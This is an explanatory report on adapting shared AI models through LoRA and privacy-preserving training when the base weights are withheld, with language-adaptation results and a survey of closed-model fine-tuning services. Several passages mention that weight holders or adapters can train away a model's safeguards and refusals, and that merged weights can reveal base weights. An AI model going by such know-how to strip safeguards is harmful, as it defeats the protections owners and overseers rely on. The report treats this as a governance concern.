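# Fine-tuning shared AI models without access to their plaintext weights

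## What does it mean to adapt a model whose weights stay hidden?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on new examples so that it works better in a particular language, field or job. Whoever does it normally has the model's weights, the numbers by which a computer multiplies an input to produce an output. A large model has billions of them. Some proposals for international AI governance would have several states share one powerful model but give the weights to only some of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, describes a US-led alliance that trains a frontier model together. Users in member states would reach the model either over a network or through a licensed body in their own country that holds the weights. A state with only network access could query the model but would have no weights to train.

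In these arrangements, the owner is the company or state that made the model and supplies it, and a beneficiary is a state that may use it under the agreement. Base weights are the numbers that make up the shared model before any state has adapted it. Plaintext weights are unencrypted, so anyone who holds them can copy and run them. Non-release is the rule that no beneficiary ever obtains the base weights in plaintext.

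### A library with the text but not the weights

The National Library of Norway (2026) made Borealis, a family of language models tuned for Norwegian, by further training Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google lets anyone download. The largest Borealis model has 27 billion weights. Sigma2, which supplies the library's computing power, says in *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) that the Norwegian models cannot match the largest international ones in size, but that a model refined on a narrow domain can beat a far larger one in that domain.

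Some of the training text came from newspapers, under licence. In December 2025 the library signed an agreement with Kopinor, which represents Norwegian authors and publishers. The *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) costs 45 million kroner a year and allows the library to train models on the text and share them. The library may not pass the text itself to third parties, who would need their own agreement with the rightsholders.

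Suppose Norway joins an agreement on a much larger model whose weights will not be released. The library still has its newspapers and wants the shared model to write good Nynorsk, the less common of the two written forms of Norwegian. The library could bring Gemma's weights to the text, but the owner of this model will not send its weights, and the library is not allowed to send the text to the owner.

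### Why a copy cannot be taken back

Developers have reason to withhold a model's weights because they lose much of their control over the model once they transfer them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for policymakers, describes this problem for models that anyone may download. Hosting sites can remove a file, which stops casual users, but a determined user will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer who has published the weights also cannot make anybody install a repair, whereas the owner of a closed model can repair a flaw for all users at once. Holders of the weights can also train the safeguards away, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that they can do this where the developer cannot see it. Because these risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them, *The 2026 Singapore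 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of released models as a shared international interest.

Giving weights to one government ministry under contract differs from publishing them, but the owner would have no sure way to confirm that the ministry had deleted every copy when the agreement ended. The ministry might guard its copy well, but each additional site gives thieves another target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

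The same review, however, lists adaptation to under-resourced minority languages and to legal drafting among the benefits of open weights. Under the non-release rule, a beneficiary loses the ability to adapt the model that the Norwegian library had with Gemma, and any method of adaptation has to restore that ability in some other way.

### Low-rank adaptation

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplication. Within a layer, a list of d numbers, x, represents a piece of text. The computer multiplies x by W, a d-by-d grid (a matrix) of weights, to get a new list, y = Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every such matrix. This produces a complete model that is as large as the original and has similar weights, so an owner who gave it to a beneficiary would effectively be releasing the original.

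Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a lighter method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it:

y = Wx + BAx

A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r, the rank, is a small number that the trainer picks. A reduces the d numbers of x to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers back into d. The correction BAx can therefore respond to only r features of the input, which is why it is called "low-rank". A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BAx is zero at first and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. (Practitioners also multiply BAx by a constant, which doesn't affect anything below.) The adapter is the set of trained A and B matrices from all the layers that have them.

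If d = 8,192, a plausible width for a large model, and r = 16, then A and B each hold 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, or 262,144 in all. W holds 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864, so the adapter is 1/256 the size of the matrix it modifies. For any square matrix, the ratio is 2r to d, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter.

The saving can be even larger over a whole model, because a trainer can leave some matrices without an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, using r = 4 and adapters on only two kinds of matrix. This shrank the file they had to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Later experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* suggest that Hu and colleagues adapted too few matrices. Adapters on only the attention matrices, which each layer uses to relate words to one another, learned worse than adapters on all the matrices, even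 with the same number of trainable values.

An adapter is useless by itself because it only computes a correction to Wx, and someone still has to compute Wx with the base model. Hu and colleagues noted that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would fit in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, but the base model takes up 350 of those gigabytes. This is convenient when the base weights are not released, because a beneficiary could take its adapter home on a memory stick without obtaining the model.

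For speed, operators often merge the adapter into the base weights, which gives a single matrix W′ = W + BA. Anyone who holds W′ can run the adapted model without the owner, and anyone who also holds the adapter can subtract it to recover W. Withholding the adapter may not help much, because Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered base weights from several merged versions of one model without seeing any of the adapters. Giving someone the merged weights in plaintext therefore has to count as releasing the model.

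### Why training needs weights that never change

The equations show that the adapter can't be trained without W, even though W stays frozen.

Training runs in two directions. In the forward pass the computer takes a stretch of text through all the layers, obtains a prediction of the next word, and measures how wrong it was. In the backward pass it works from the last layer to the first and computes, for each number it might adjust, how much a small change would raise or lower the error. That quantity is the gradient. Write g for the gradient at a layer's output y, a list of d numbers. The chain rule of calculus then gives three results for the layer, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places:

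- the gradient for B is g(Ax)ᵀ
- the gradient for A is Bᵀg xᵀ
- the signal to pass back to the layer before is (W + BA)ᵀg

Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-LoRA*, give the same three formulas with the matrices written the other way round. (Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero on the very first step, and only B moves.)

W does not appear in the first two lines, so if an outside party supplied x and g, a beneficiary could update both adapter matrices on an ordinary computer without using any base weights. But computing x takes a forward pass through all the earlier layers, each of which multiplies by its own W, and computing g takes a backward pass through all the later layers, each of which multiplies by its own Wᵀ, as the third line requires. In an eighty-layer model, computing the gradient for an adapter in the first layer therefore requires a backward pass through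 the other seventy-nine.

LoRA does avoid computing the gradient for W, a d by d matrix that ordinary fine-tuning computes for every token, the word fragment that is a model's unit of text. Thinking Machines counted the multiplications per token for one square matrix and found 3d² for ordinary fine-tuning, against 2d² + 6dr for LoRA. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, that is about 201 million against 135 million. The number of trainable values falls by a factor of 256, but the arithmetic falls by only about a third. Of the 135 million multiplications that remain, 134.2 million, or 99.4%, are by base weights. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, also notes that the cut in trainable values can far exceed the cut in time or memory.

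Cleverer training methods still need W. Zhang and colleagues save memory by storing a compressed version of x and approximating the gradient for A, but they use W to compute the signal to earlier layers exactly. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) drops the backward pass. It uses trial and error to adjust a set of numbers placed in front of the input, but each trial still sends the text forward through the base weights. So for every token of the library's newspapers, some machine has to multiply by W. An agreement can settle where that machine is and who can look inside it.

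### Three secrets

An adaptation job is one run that trains an adapter on a beneficiary's data. It involves three things that one party may want to hide from another. *SecP-Tuning* lists them as the developer's parameters, the data owner's data and the fine-tuned parameters. For a shared model, these are the base weights, the beneficiary's texts and the adapter.

The owner may see the base weights, but under non-release they stay hidden from every beneficiary and from anyone else who could copy them, such as a cloud company that rents out the machines.

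The beneficiary may see its own data, but the model's owner should not. In the Norwegian case, the reason is a licence. A state would have stronger reasons to withhold case files or defence documents, especially if the owner is a foreign company or government.

Who should hold the adapter is a harder question, because both sides have a claim to it. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) leaves it entirely with the party that supplied the data. *SecP-Tuning* does the same with the parameters it trains, because they may have memorised some of the text. That seems the natural default, but the owner of a powerful shared model has a reason to want access that neither paper had to consider. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards, and the owner cannot check an adapter for this without seeing it. Beneficiaries will also differ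 in how much secrecy they want. The Norwegian library publishes its models, while a security service would want to keep even the existence of an adapter secret. A separate concern is that an adapter might reveal something about the base weights.

Much of the technical work starts from the problem of hiding the data, not the model. Frery and colleagues, for example, assume that the base model is public and have in mind a hospital or law firm that wants to hide its records from a rented server. Non-release also requires that the party with the data not see the model. The intermediate values must be hidden too, because each layer's x and g depend on both the text and the weights, and the machine has to keep many of them in memory between the forward and backward passes.

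### Enclaves, key holders and computing on hidden numbers

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Attestation is a signed hardware report that lets a remote party check which software an enclave is running. Together they would let the owner and the library each confirm, before sending anything, that the machine will run only the agreed training program. The weights and the newspapers are in plaintext inside the enclave, so they stay secret only if the hardware protection holds.

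Key holders each hold part of the key to the encrypted weights. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes the usual construction, threshold encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a single public key but decryption takes contributions from a minimum number of holders, say three out of five. The full key need never exist in one place. In the scheme that *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) sets out for a different purpose, the trustees create the key jointly and each keeps only a share. Key holders control when the weights are unlocked but not what happens to the plaintext afterwards, which is a good reason to pair them with an enclave. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) combines the two for the sale of secret inventions, and warns that the holders might collude.

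Multi-party computation (MPC) is a protocol by which several parties compute on data split among them, so that none sees the whole. The simplest way to split a number is to subtract a random one from it. Suppose two parties share the number 37, using remainders after division by 100. One gets a random number, such as 81, and the other gets 37 − 81 = −44, which becomes 56 when 100 is added. Each share alone is random, but together they sum to 137, which leaves a remainder of 37. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they typically have to exchange messages to multiply them, and training consists mostly of multiplication.

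Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows calculation on data without decrypting it. Frery and colleagues used it to let a server multiply encrypted text by W while the data owner kept the adapter and did the rest of the arithmetic. Their system took about 216 seconds per token on a laptop graphics processor, for a model whose one billion weights were not secret.

### A reference job

Costs are comparable only when they refer to the same job, so from here on this report compares the cost of training one adapter with a single pass through 10 million tokens of text. That is very roughly ten thousand newspaper articles.

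A rank-16 adapter has room for the information in ten thousand articles. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text carries about one bit per token, and cites work in which networks stored about two bits per trainable number. Its figures for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, imply that rank-16 adapters on all the matrices have about 44 million trainable numbers in total. They could therefore store about 88 million bits, while the text contains about 10 million. Norwegian may carry more than one bit per token for a model that knows it poorly, but the adapters have capacity to spare. This estimate covers only storage, so it doesn't show whether the model would learn to write Nynorsk.

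Adapting a model takes little computation when its weights are in plaintext. Hu and colleagues trained adapters for GPT-3 at 43.1 tokens per second per graphics processor on the V100, a chip that was already some years old in 2021. At that rate, 10 million tokens take about 64 processor-hours, spread over enough processors to hold the model. Current chips are much faster, so this figure is best treated as an upper limit for a model of that size. The training takes about two multiplications per base weight per token, or 3.5 × 10¹⁸ for 10 million tokens and 175 billion weights.

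A state would also fine-tune the model more than once. Under the Norwegian library's agreement with Kopinor, publishers can list articles for removal, and every three months the library has to remove them from its corpus. Laws also change, and an adapter trained for one set of base weights generally will not work with the next version of the model.

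## What would a state want to change, and can a small adapter do it?

A state that wants a shared model to work better for it does not have to train an adapter. It could instead:

- put instructions in the prompt, such as a style guide or a few worked examples that its software sends with every question
- use document retrieval, in which software searches a collection for passages that bear on the question and copies them into the prompt
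- ask for continued pretraining, which means training the model further on billions of words of ordinary text, as its makers did at the start

Prompts and retrieval work without access to the weights, and they are easy to undo. But the model has to process the added text again with every question, and its answers still depend on skills it already has. For example, a style guide that tells a model to write Nynorsk is a poor way to teach Nynorsk to a model that has seen little of it.

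### Language: Iceland gave its text to the owner

About 350,000 people speak Icelandic, so the web contains little Icelandic text. In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister took a delegation to American technology companies, and Miðeind, an Icelandic language-software company, began working with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes an earlier attempt in which Miðeind fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the model still could not write grammatical Icelandic.

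With GPT-4, the team used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. GPT-4 wrote four answers to a prompt, and one of 40 volunteers picked the best and corrected it. OpenAI says this works with just 100 examples, but it gives no scores, and its sample of GPT-4's Icelandic after one round still needed corrections to grammar and spelling.

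Iceland also supplied OpenAI with more than 4 billion words of text, and OpenAI used Icelandic data in GPT-4 Turbo and later models, according to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024) from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. The government could share so much because it had published its language data under open licences. It had also agreed with the Writers' Union to cut book manuscripts into pieces of about 500 words and shuffle them, so that nobody could reassemble a book. Norway's library cannot share its newspapers as freely.

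An adapter might not have been able to do this job. At one bit per token, and counting only one token per word, 4 billion words carry 4 billion bits, about 45 times what a rank-16 adapter for an eight-billion-weight model could store. This overstates the need, because a model can learn a language from a collection of text without memorising it. Still, small adapters do fall behind in experiments with large bodies of text.

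### What LoRA can and cannot teach

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of short programming problems. The best adapter, at rank 256, solved 22.4%, roughly what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion tokens. The gap was wider for mathematics, where full fine-tuning peaked at 29.3% on school-level problems and LoRA at 20.3%.

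LoRA did better when the training data consisted of questions and answers. On 73 million tokens of programming exercises, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, solving just under 50% of the problems. After four passes through the same data, rank 64 reached 41.7% and rank 16 reached 35.8%. By the storage estimate, a rank-16 adapter has just about enough room for 73 million tokens, so having enough room doesn't guarantee that an adapter will learn as well as full fine-tuning.

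Thinking Machines later tested a wider range of ranks, from 1 to 512, on newer Llama and Qwen models, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every case. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. On data for instruction following and reasoning, adapters improved as fast as full fine-tuning up to a point that depended on their rank, and more slowly after that. These supervised experiments measured how well a model predicted text, not how good its answers were, and none was designed to teach a new language.

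Very small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning, where the model tries a task and training rewards success, because each attempt supplies only about one bit of information. In one experiment, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. The training used 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gave about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million trainable numbers.

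A small adapter therefore suits a state that wants to change how a model answers, such as its tone, terminology or report layout. A somewhat higher rank would be a sensible precaution for the 10-million-token reference job. With plaintext weights, raising the rank from 16 to 64 adds less than 2% to the arithmetic in a matrix 8,192 numbers wide.

### Adapters for Icelandic and Hungarian

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, trained rank-62 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B in 12 languages, using up to 100 million tokens of web text for each. Translation from English into those languages improved on average from 11.6 to 15.6, on a measure of overlap with a human translation. But reading comprehension in the same languages fell from 66.5% to 56.6%, and the average on general tests fell from 63.1 to 56.1.

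These experiments may understate how well LoRA works. Gurgurov and colleagues were proposing a different method, which retrains only the weights of neurons that respond mainly to the target language, and they gave LoRA the same training settings as their own method. Their method raised the average language score without the loss of general ability. However, it changes rows and columns of the base matrices, so a beneficiary that received the new values would hold near-copies of the old ones. The owner could instead release only the differences between the two.

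Csibi, Gortka and colleagues (2026) used far more text in *Racka*, a Hungarian project. They adapted Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, using rank-64 adapters and 160 billion tokens. They also retrained the model's vocabulary, so this was not an ordinary small adapter. The adapted model, Racka-4B, scored almost the same as the original on their translated general tests and slightly better on two Hungarian test suites.

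*Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the settings Qwen's makers recommend, which let the model reason step by step before it answers. Racka then scored 15.8 points below the original on the translated tests. The table gives some of the paper's results and the Icelandic results from Gurgurov and colleagues.

| Adapted model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
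| Llama 3.1 8B, Icelandic, rank 62 | Translation into Icelandic | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| | Reading comprehension in Icelandic | 62.7 | 50.9 |
| | General knowledge | 58.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Hungarian, rank 64 (Racka) | Hungarian spelling | 94.1 | 97.8 |
| | Real users' questions in Hungarian | 59.9 | 13.9 |
| | Following instructions | 82.3 | 56.7 |
| | Programming | 92.0 | 29.9 |

One reason for caution is that Osváth and colleagues work at the institute that made a competing family of Hungarian models, though they criticise those models too. The 15.8-point gap also comes from machine-translated tests, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that such tests in Icelandic commonly contain badly flawed questions when nobody has checked them. On tests written for Hungarian, Racka's average accuracy was only 3.6 points behind. The collapse on users' questions seems to come largely from the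 reasoning mode, because Csibi and colleagues had measured 57 on the same test with reasoning switched off.

Even so, both projects improved the model's command of the language but damaged other skills. Osváth and colleagues cite a similar result for Marathi, an Indian language, where human judges often preferred the adapted model even though its test scores had dropped.

### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of old skills during new training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the text it is given. If all of that text is Icelandic, a change that improves Icelandic but damages arithmetic still reduces the error. Replay counters this by mixing in some of the owner's original training data, so that damage to arithmetic adds to the measured error.

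LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the programming exercises averaged 50.9% on tests of common sense and school science with a rank-64 adapter and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. But after training on mathematics, their rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so its advantage doesn't come only from learning less. LoRA forgot more when the learning rate was high, though.

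Csibi and colleagues did use replay. English, German and program code made up more than half of their training text, and the model still forgot. Osváth and colleagues could not determine the cause from the available data. One plausible explanation is that the mix was raw text, whereas Qwen3-4B had learned to follow instructions and reason at a later stage, from other kinds of data. That stage mattered a lot for another Hungarian model, PULI Trio-Q. Its score on a Hungarian knowledge test fell from 48.5 to 4.7 after continued pretraining, then rose to 59.6 after training on examples of instructions and conversations.

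A good replay mix would therefore contain instruction examples as well as ordinary text, but only the owner of a closed model has the original data. The owner might have to supply a sample for each adaptation job, and may want to keep that sample secret too. Csibi and colleagues used public text as a substitute. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) used substitute data to estimate which changes to the adapter would most harm old skills, and penalised those changes. This preserved about four percentage points more of the old performance than plain LoRA, and a broader choice of substitute data worked better. A heavier penalty reduced forgetting further, but the model learned less or took longer to learn.

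LoRA also makes forgetting reversible. The base weights never change, so the operator can switch the adapter off to get the old skills back. A ministry could use the adapter for letters in Icelandic and the plain model for programming. Switching doesn't help with a task that needs both sets of skills, such as working through the figures in an Icelandic tax case.

### The vocabulary an adapter leaves alone

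Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. The developer creates this list before pretraining, using data usually dominated by English and a few other languages. Csibi and colleagues found that Qwen3's tokenizer uses an average of 1.57 tokens per English word, 2.05 per German word and 3.13 per Hungarian word. A Hungarian text therefore takes about twice as much computation as an English text with the same number of words, both in training and in every later use. The 10 million tokens of the reference job would cover about 6.4 million English words or 3.2 million Hungarian words.

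An ordinary adapter doesn't change this, because it corrects multiplications inside the layers and doesn't alter the list of tokens or the table that holds a row of numbers for each one. Csibi and colleagues had to change both. They put 32,000 Hungarian tokens into the list, mostly in place of rare tokens from non-Latin scripts, and set each new row to the average of the old rows for the fragments that made up the token. Then they trained the table along with the adapter. The new list lowered Hungarian to 1.66 tokens per word and raised English to 1.94.

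This would be awkward under non-release because the rows of the table are base weights. A beneficiary that received the new table would have most of the old one in slightly altered form, so the table would have to stay with the base weights. Each language adapted this way would probably also need its own table, since Hungarian gained partly at the expense of other languages.

### Law and public administration

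Much of what a ministry needs from a model depends on giving it the right text, such as the current statute or the ruling that interprets it. Retrieval suits this well. An official can check the passage an answer relies on, and when the law changes, staff can replace a document instead of training a new adapter. Articles that Norwegian publishers withdraw would be equally easy to remove from the collection.

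An adapter is more useful for the form of official writing. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson, 2025) used LoRA to teach two open models to summarise rulings of Iceland's Supreme Court. It first trained rank-256 adapters on about 5,000 long rulings, then used rank 128 to train on 2,013 pairs of rulings and lawyers' summaries. A lawyer scored summaries of 25 rulings on a scale of 1 to 5. The best model got 4.04 for its Icelandic and 2.68 for legal accuracy, while summaries by lawyers got 4.96 and 4.80. The models often left out key arguments and relevant statutes, and sometimes contradicted themselves about the outcome.

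The best model was GPT-SW3, which has only 1.3 billion weights but was pretrained on a large collection of Nordic text. Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining text was mostly English, got 2.92 for its Icelandic after the same two stages. Training on the rulings had made it far better at predicting legal Icelandic, but it still wrote worse Icelandic than the smaller model. Both models are weak by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what a frontier model could do. Harðarson and colleagues suggest adding retrieval, which could supply missing statutes. But the full ruling was already in the prompt, so a stronger base model would probably help more with the contradictions.

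AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, has a larger collection of examples for public administration. More than 300 employees of the organisations in its Svea project spent thousands of working hours producing over 200,000 annotated data points. AI Sweden wants to fine-tune OpenAI's open models on Swedish administrative terms, legal language, municipal procedures and document structures. A prompt can describe some of these conventions but can't hold 200,000 examples, and an adapter may learn patterns that nobody has written down. Because the models' weights are open, the Swedish organisations can keep control of their data while they train.

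### Security work on secret data

When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for US national-security customers in June 2025, it said they refused less often when given classified material, understood intelligence and defence documents better, and were better at languages and dialects that matter to security work. An agency in another state might want the same changes but be unable to show its documents to the model's foreign owner.

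Retrieval is mostly the better way to supply facts from secret files, because an agency's software can check an officer's clearance before it copies a passage into the prompt. An adapter trained on all the files may memorise parts of them, and anyone who can use it may be able to extract those parts, whatever their clearance. But with every question, retrieval sends secret passages to the machine that runs the shared model, so the agency needs to protect that machine whether or not it trains an adapter.

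An adapter is the better tool for patterns that run through many files, such as abbreviations, the format of an intelligence report or the dialect in a set of intercepted messages. If the agency has only a few million words of that dialect, they fit easily within a small adapter's capacity. The results for Icelandic and Hungarian suggest that the adapter would improve the model's handling of the dialect's forms more than its reasoning about what the messages mean.

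The owner trains refusals into the model, and instructions in a prompt may not change them. An adapter could, but it might also weaken the owner's safeguards.

### Do stronger models make fine-tuning unnecessary?

A new generation of models can make years of work adapting older ones seem unnecessary. GPT-4 wrote much better Icelandic than its predecessors before the volunteers had corrected any answers, whereas 300,000 examples had not fixed GPT-3's Icelandic. Osváth and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, with no Hungarian adaptation, beat ChatPULI, an adapted Llama model with twice as many weights, on all five translated tests.

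ChatPULI did better on questions about Hungary itself, correctly answering 17.4% of a set of Hungarian factual questions, against 8.4% for Qwen3-4B and 11.1% for the Llama model it was built from. All three scores are low, and retrieval might supply such facts with fewer resources than training, but general improvements in models had not supplied them.

Irish has been tested more recently, with much larger models. Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Opus 4.8 handled Irish better overall than any Claude model tested before it. GLM 5.2, an open model, ranked above several widely used closed ones. But Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. The agency, which promotes the Irish-speaking regions, concludes that gains in English from making a model larger do not necessarily carry over to Irish. Google, OpenAI and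 Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

So the case for a language adapter is getting weaker, but unevenly, and a small country cannot count on the next model to be better at its language. The case for adapting a model to secret documents or unpublished office conventions is firmer, because the model's owner cannot train on text it has never received. In either case, a state would do well to first test the unadapted model, with good prompts and retrieval, on questions written by its own speakers. Osváth and colleagues report that training Racka took 18,386 processor-hours and cost about 20,500 euros, and that it scored lower than the model it was built from on most of their tests.

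## What customization do owners of closed models allow today?

If the unadapted model fails such a test, a state can ask the company that owns it to adapt it. Several companies adapt models for customers without giving them the weights. Sometimes the company's staff adapt the model, and sometimes the customer supplies examples and the company's machines train the model on them.

### A localised ChatGPT

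OpenAI (2025) offers governments a programme called OpenAI for Countries. The company helps partner countries build data centres and provides a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. In return, the partners invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

OpenAI is testing a localised ChatGPT with students in Estonia, using local curricula and teaching methods. It announced the pilot in February 2026 in its localisation policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. The policy doesn't explain whether OpenAI trained the model on Estonian material or only gave it instructions.

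Some of the policy's limits, which OpenAI calls red lines, apply wherever its models run, including in partner countries. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction, and it will not let anyone use them to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life.

OpenAI makes further commitments for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer in these products, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI will also mark anything it adds.

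Most of what the Norwegian library or a Swedish municipality wants would fit within these limits, because it concerns language and form. The rule about facts is harder to apply to a school tutor. A history curriculum selects which events to teach and how much time each gets, and a tutor that follows the curriculum reflects that selection. OpenAI decides whether a request changes the tone or the balance, and its policy includes no procedure for a government that disagrees.

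Hosting the model domestically would not give a state much more control over it. In its security terms for the programme, OpenAI reserves the right to approve everyone who gets access to its models. It also evaluates the risks of each new model before deploying it, and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. A country could therefore help pay for a data centre and still not get the newest model.

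### Fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI also let developers train its models on their own examples. *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the process. The customer uploads a file of at least 10 example conversations (OpenAI suggests starting with 50), picks a base model and starts the job. The trained model stays on OpenAI's servers, and the customer gets a name for it, which their software uses in place of the ordinary model's name. The customer can also see how the training error changed and try versions saved after each of the last three passes through the data.

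This arrangement hides the base weights from the customer but exposes the customer's data to the owner. The Norwegian library could not have used it for its newspapers, and a security agency would not have used it for intercepted messages.

Fine-tuning gives the customer more freedom than a localised ChatGPT does, because the customer writes the examples. Training doesn't separate tone from facts, so if a ministry's examples contain a slanted account of a war, the model may learn the slant along with the ministry's style. OpenAI can apply its rule about balance to ChatGPT because it controls the localisation. To apply the same rule to fine-tuning, it would have to check the examples or test the resulting model.

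OpenAI is now withdrawing the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of products due to close, gives three dates:

- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July 2026, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting them from everyone else.

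OpenAI had not changed this timetable by mid-November. It promised that existing fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models, but most of them will stop working soon. In October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer that fine-tunes one of these models just before the training deadline will have little more than a week to use it.

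The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said that the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini were the only models still open to fine-tuning in May. If so, none of those models will be available through OpenAI's standard service after 14 January.

OpenAI also gave only three months' notice for these four models. Its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team.

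### Why OpenAI stopped

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI gave developers its reasons. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompts are now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A year earlier, it had recommended fine-tuning to businesses and compared it to having a suit tailored.

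The explanation is plausible. It fits Iceland's experience with GPT-4, and other developers seem to have reached the same view as OpenAI. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who says that fine-tuning works but costs too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with the alternatives. (Sawers was writing for Tessl, a company that sells tools for one of those alternatives, managing the material that goes into a coding agent's prompt.)

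But falling demand is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's customers could not fine-tune its best models. They had to choose between fine-tuning GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025, and prompting a newer model. Many would have picked the newer model even if fine-tuning it would have helped them.

Sawers reports a slightly different view from Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools. Voss thinks a few specialised companies are training models more than ever, with their own staff and processors, while everyone else now works on prompts, tools and tests. A small state's language institute is probably more like the second group, but its needs may be closer to those of the first.

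### The same models at Microsoft

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and has its own service for fine-tuning them. The service uses LoRA, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. In May 2026, the models customers could fine-tune included GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, while GPT-5 fine-tuning was open only to customers in a private preview.

The customer gets a hosted copy of the adapted model and pays for it by the hour, even when nobody uses it. Microsoft removes a hosted copy after 15 days without use but keeps the trained model, so the customer can deploy it again. The customer can also keep its data in one region during training, or pay less and let Microsoft copy the data and weights elsewhere. Microsoft could give customers the adapter without releasing the base model, but its instructions cover only hosted deployment.

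One available training method teaches a model which kind of answer to prefer by showing it pairs of answers, one better than the other. Microsoft suggests using it to adapt a model to cultural preferences. A government that wanted to change more than OpenAI's localisation policy allows in ChatGPT might find this method useful, though OpenAI's red lines would still apply.

Microsoft also plans to keep fine-tuned models running longer. The table compares OpenAI's dates with those in davevoutila's February post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026).

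| Base model | Fine-tuned versions stop at OpenAI | Fine-tuned versions stop at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | One year after training ends |
| GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | One year after training ends |

For the models in the last two rows, Microsoft stops accepting training jobs when it retires the base model, and customers can use their trained models for another year. Both companies serve the same base models, so the dates reflect business decisions rather than a technical limit. Because an adapter generally works only with the base model it was trained on, a binding adaptation right could require the owner to keep that model running for a minimum period.

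### Nova Forge

Amazon lets customers change much more. It keeps the weights of its Nova models, but in December 2025 its cloud division, AWS, launched Nova Forge, a service for training them further. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, customers can start from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during the model's development, instead of the finished model. Checkpoints are available from the end of pretraining, a middle stage, and the end of the process.

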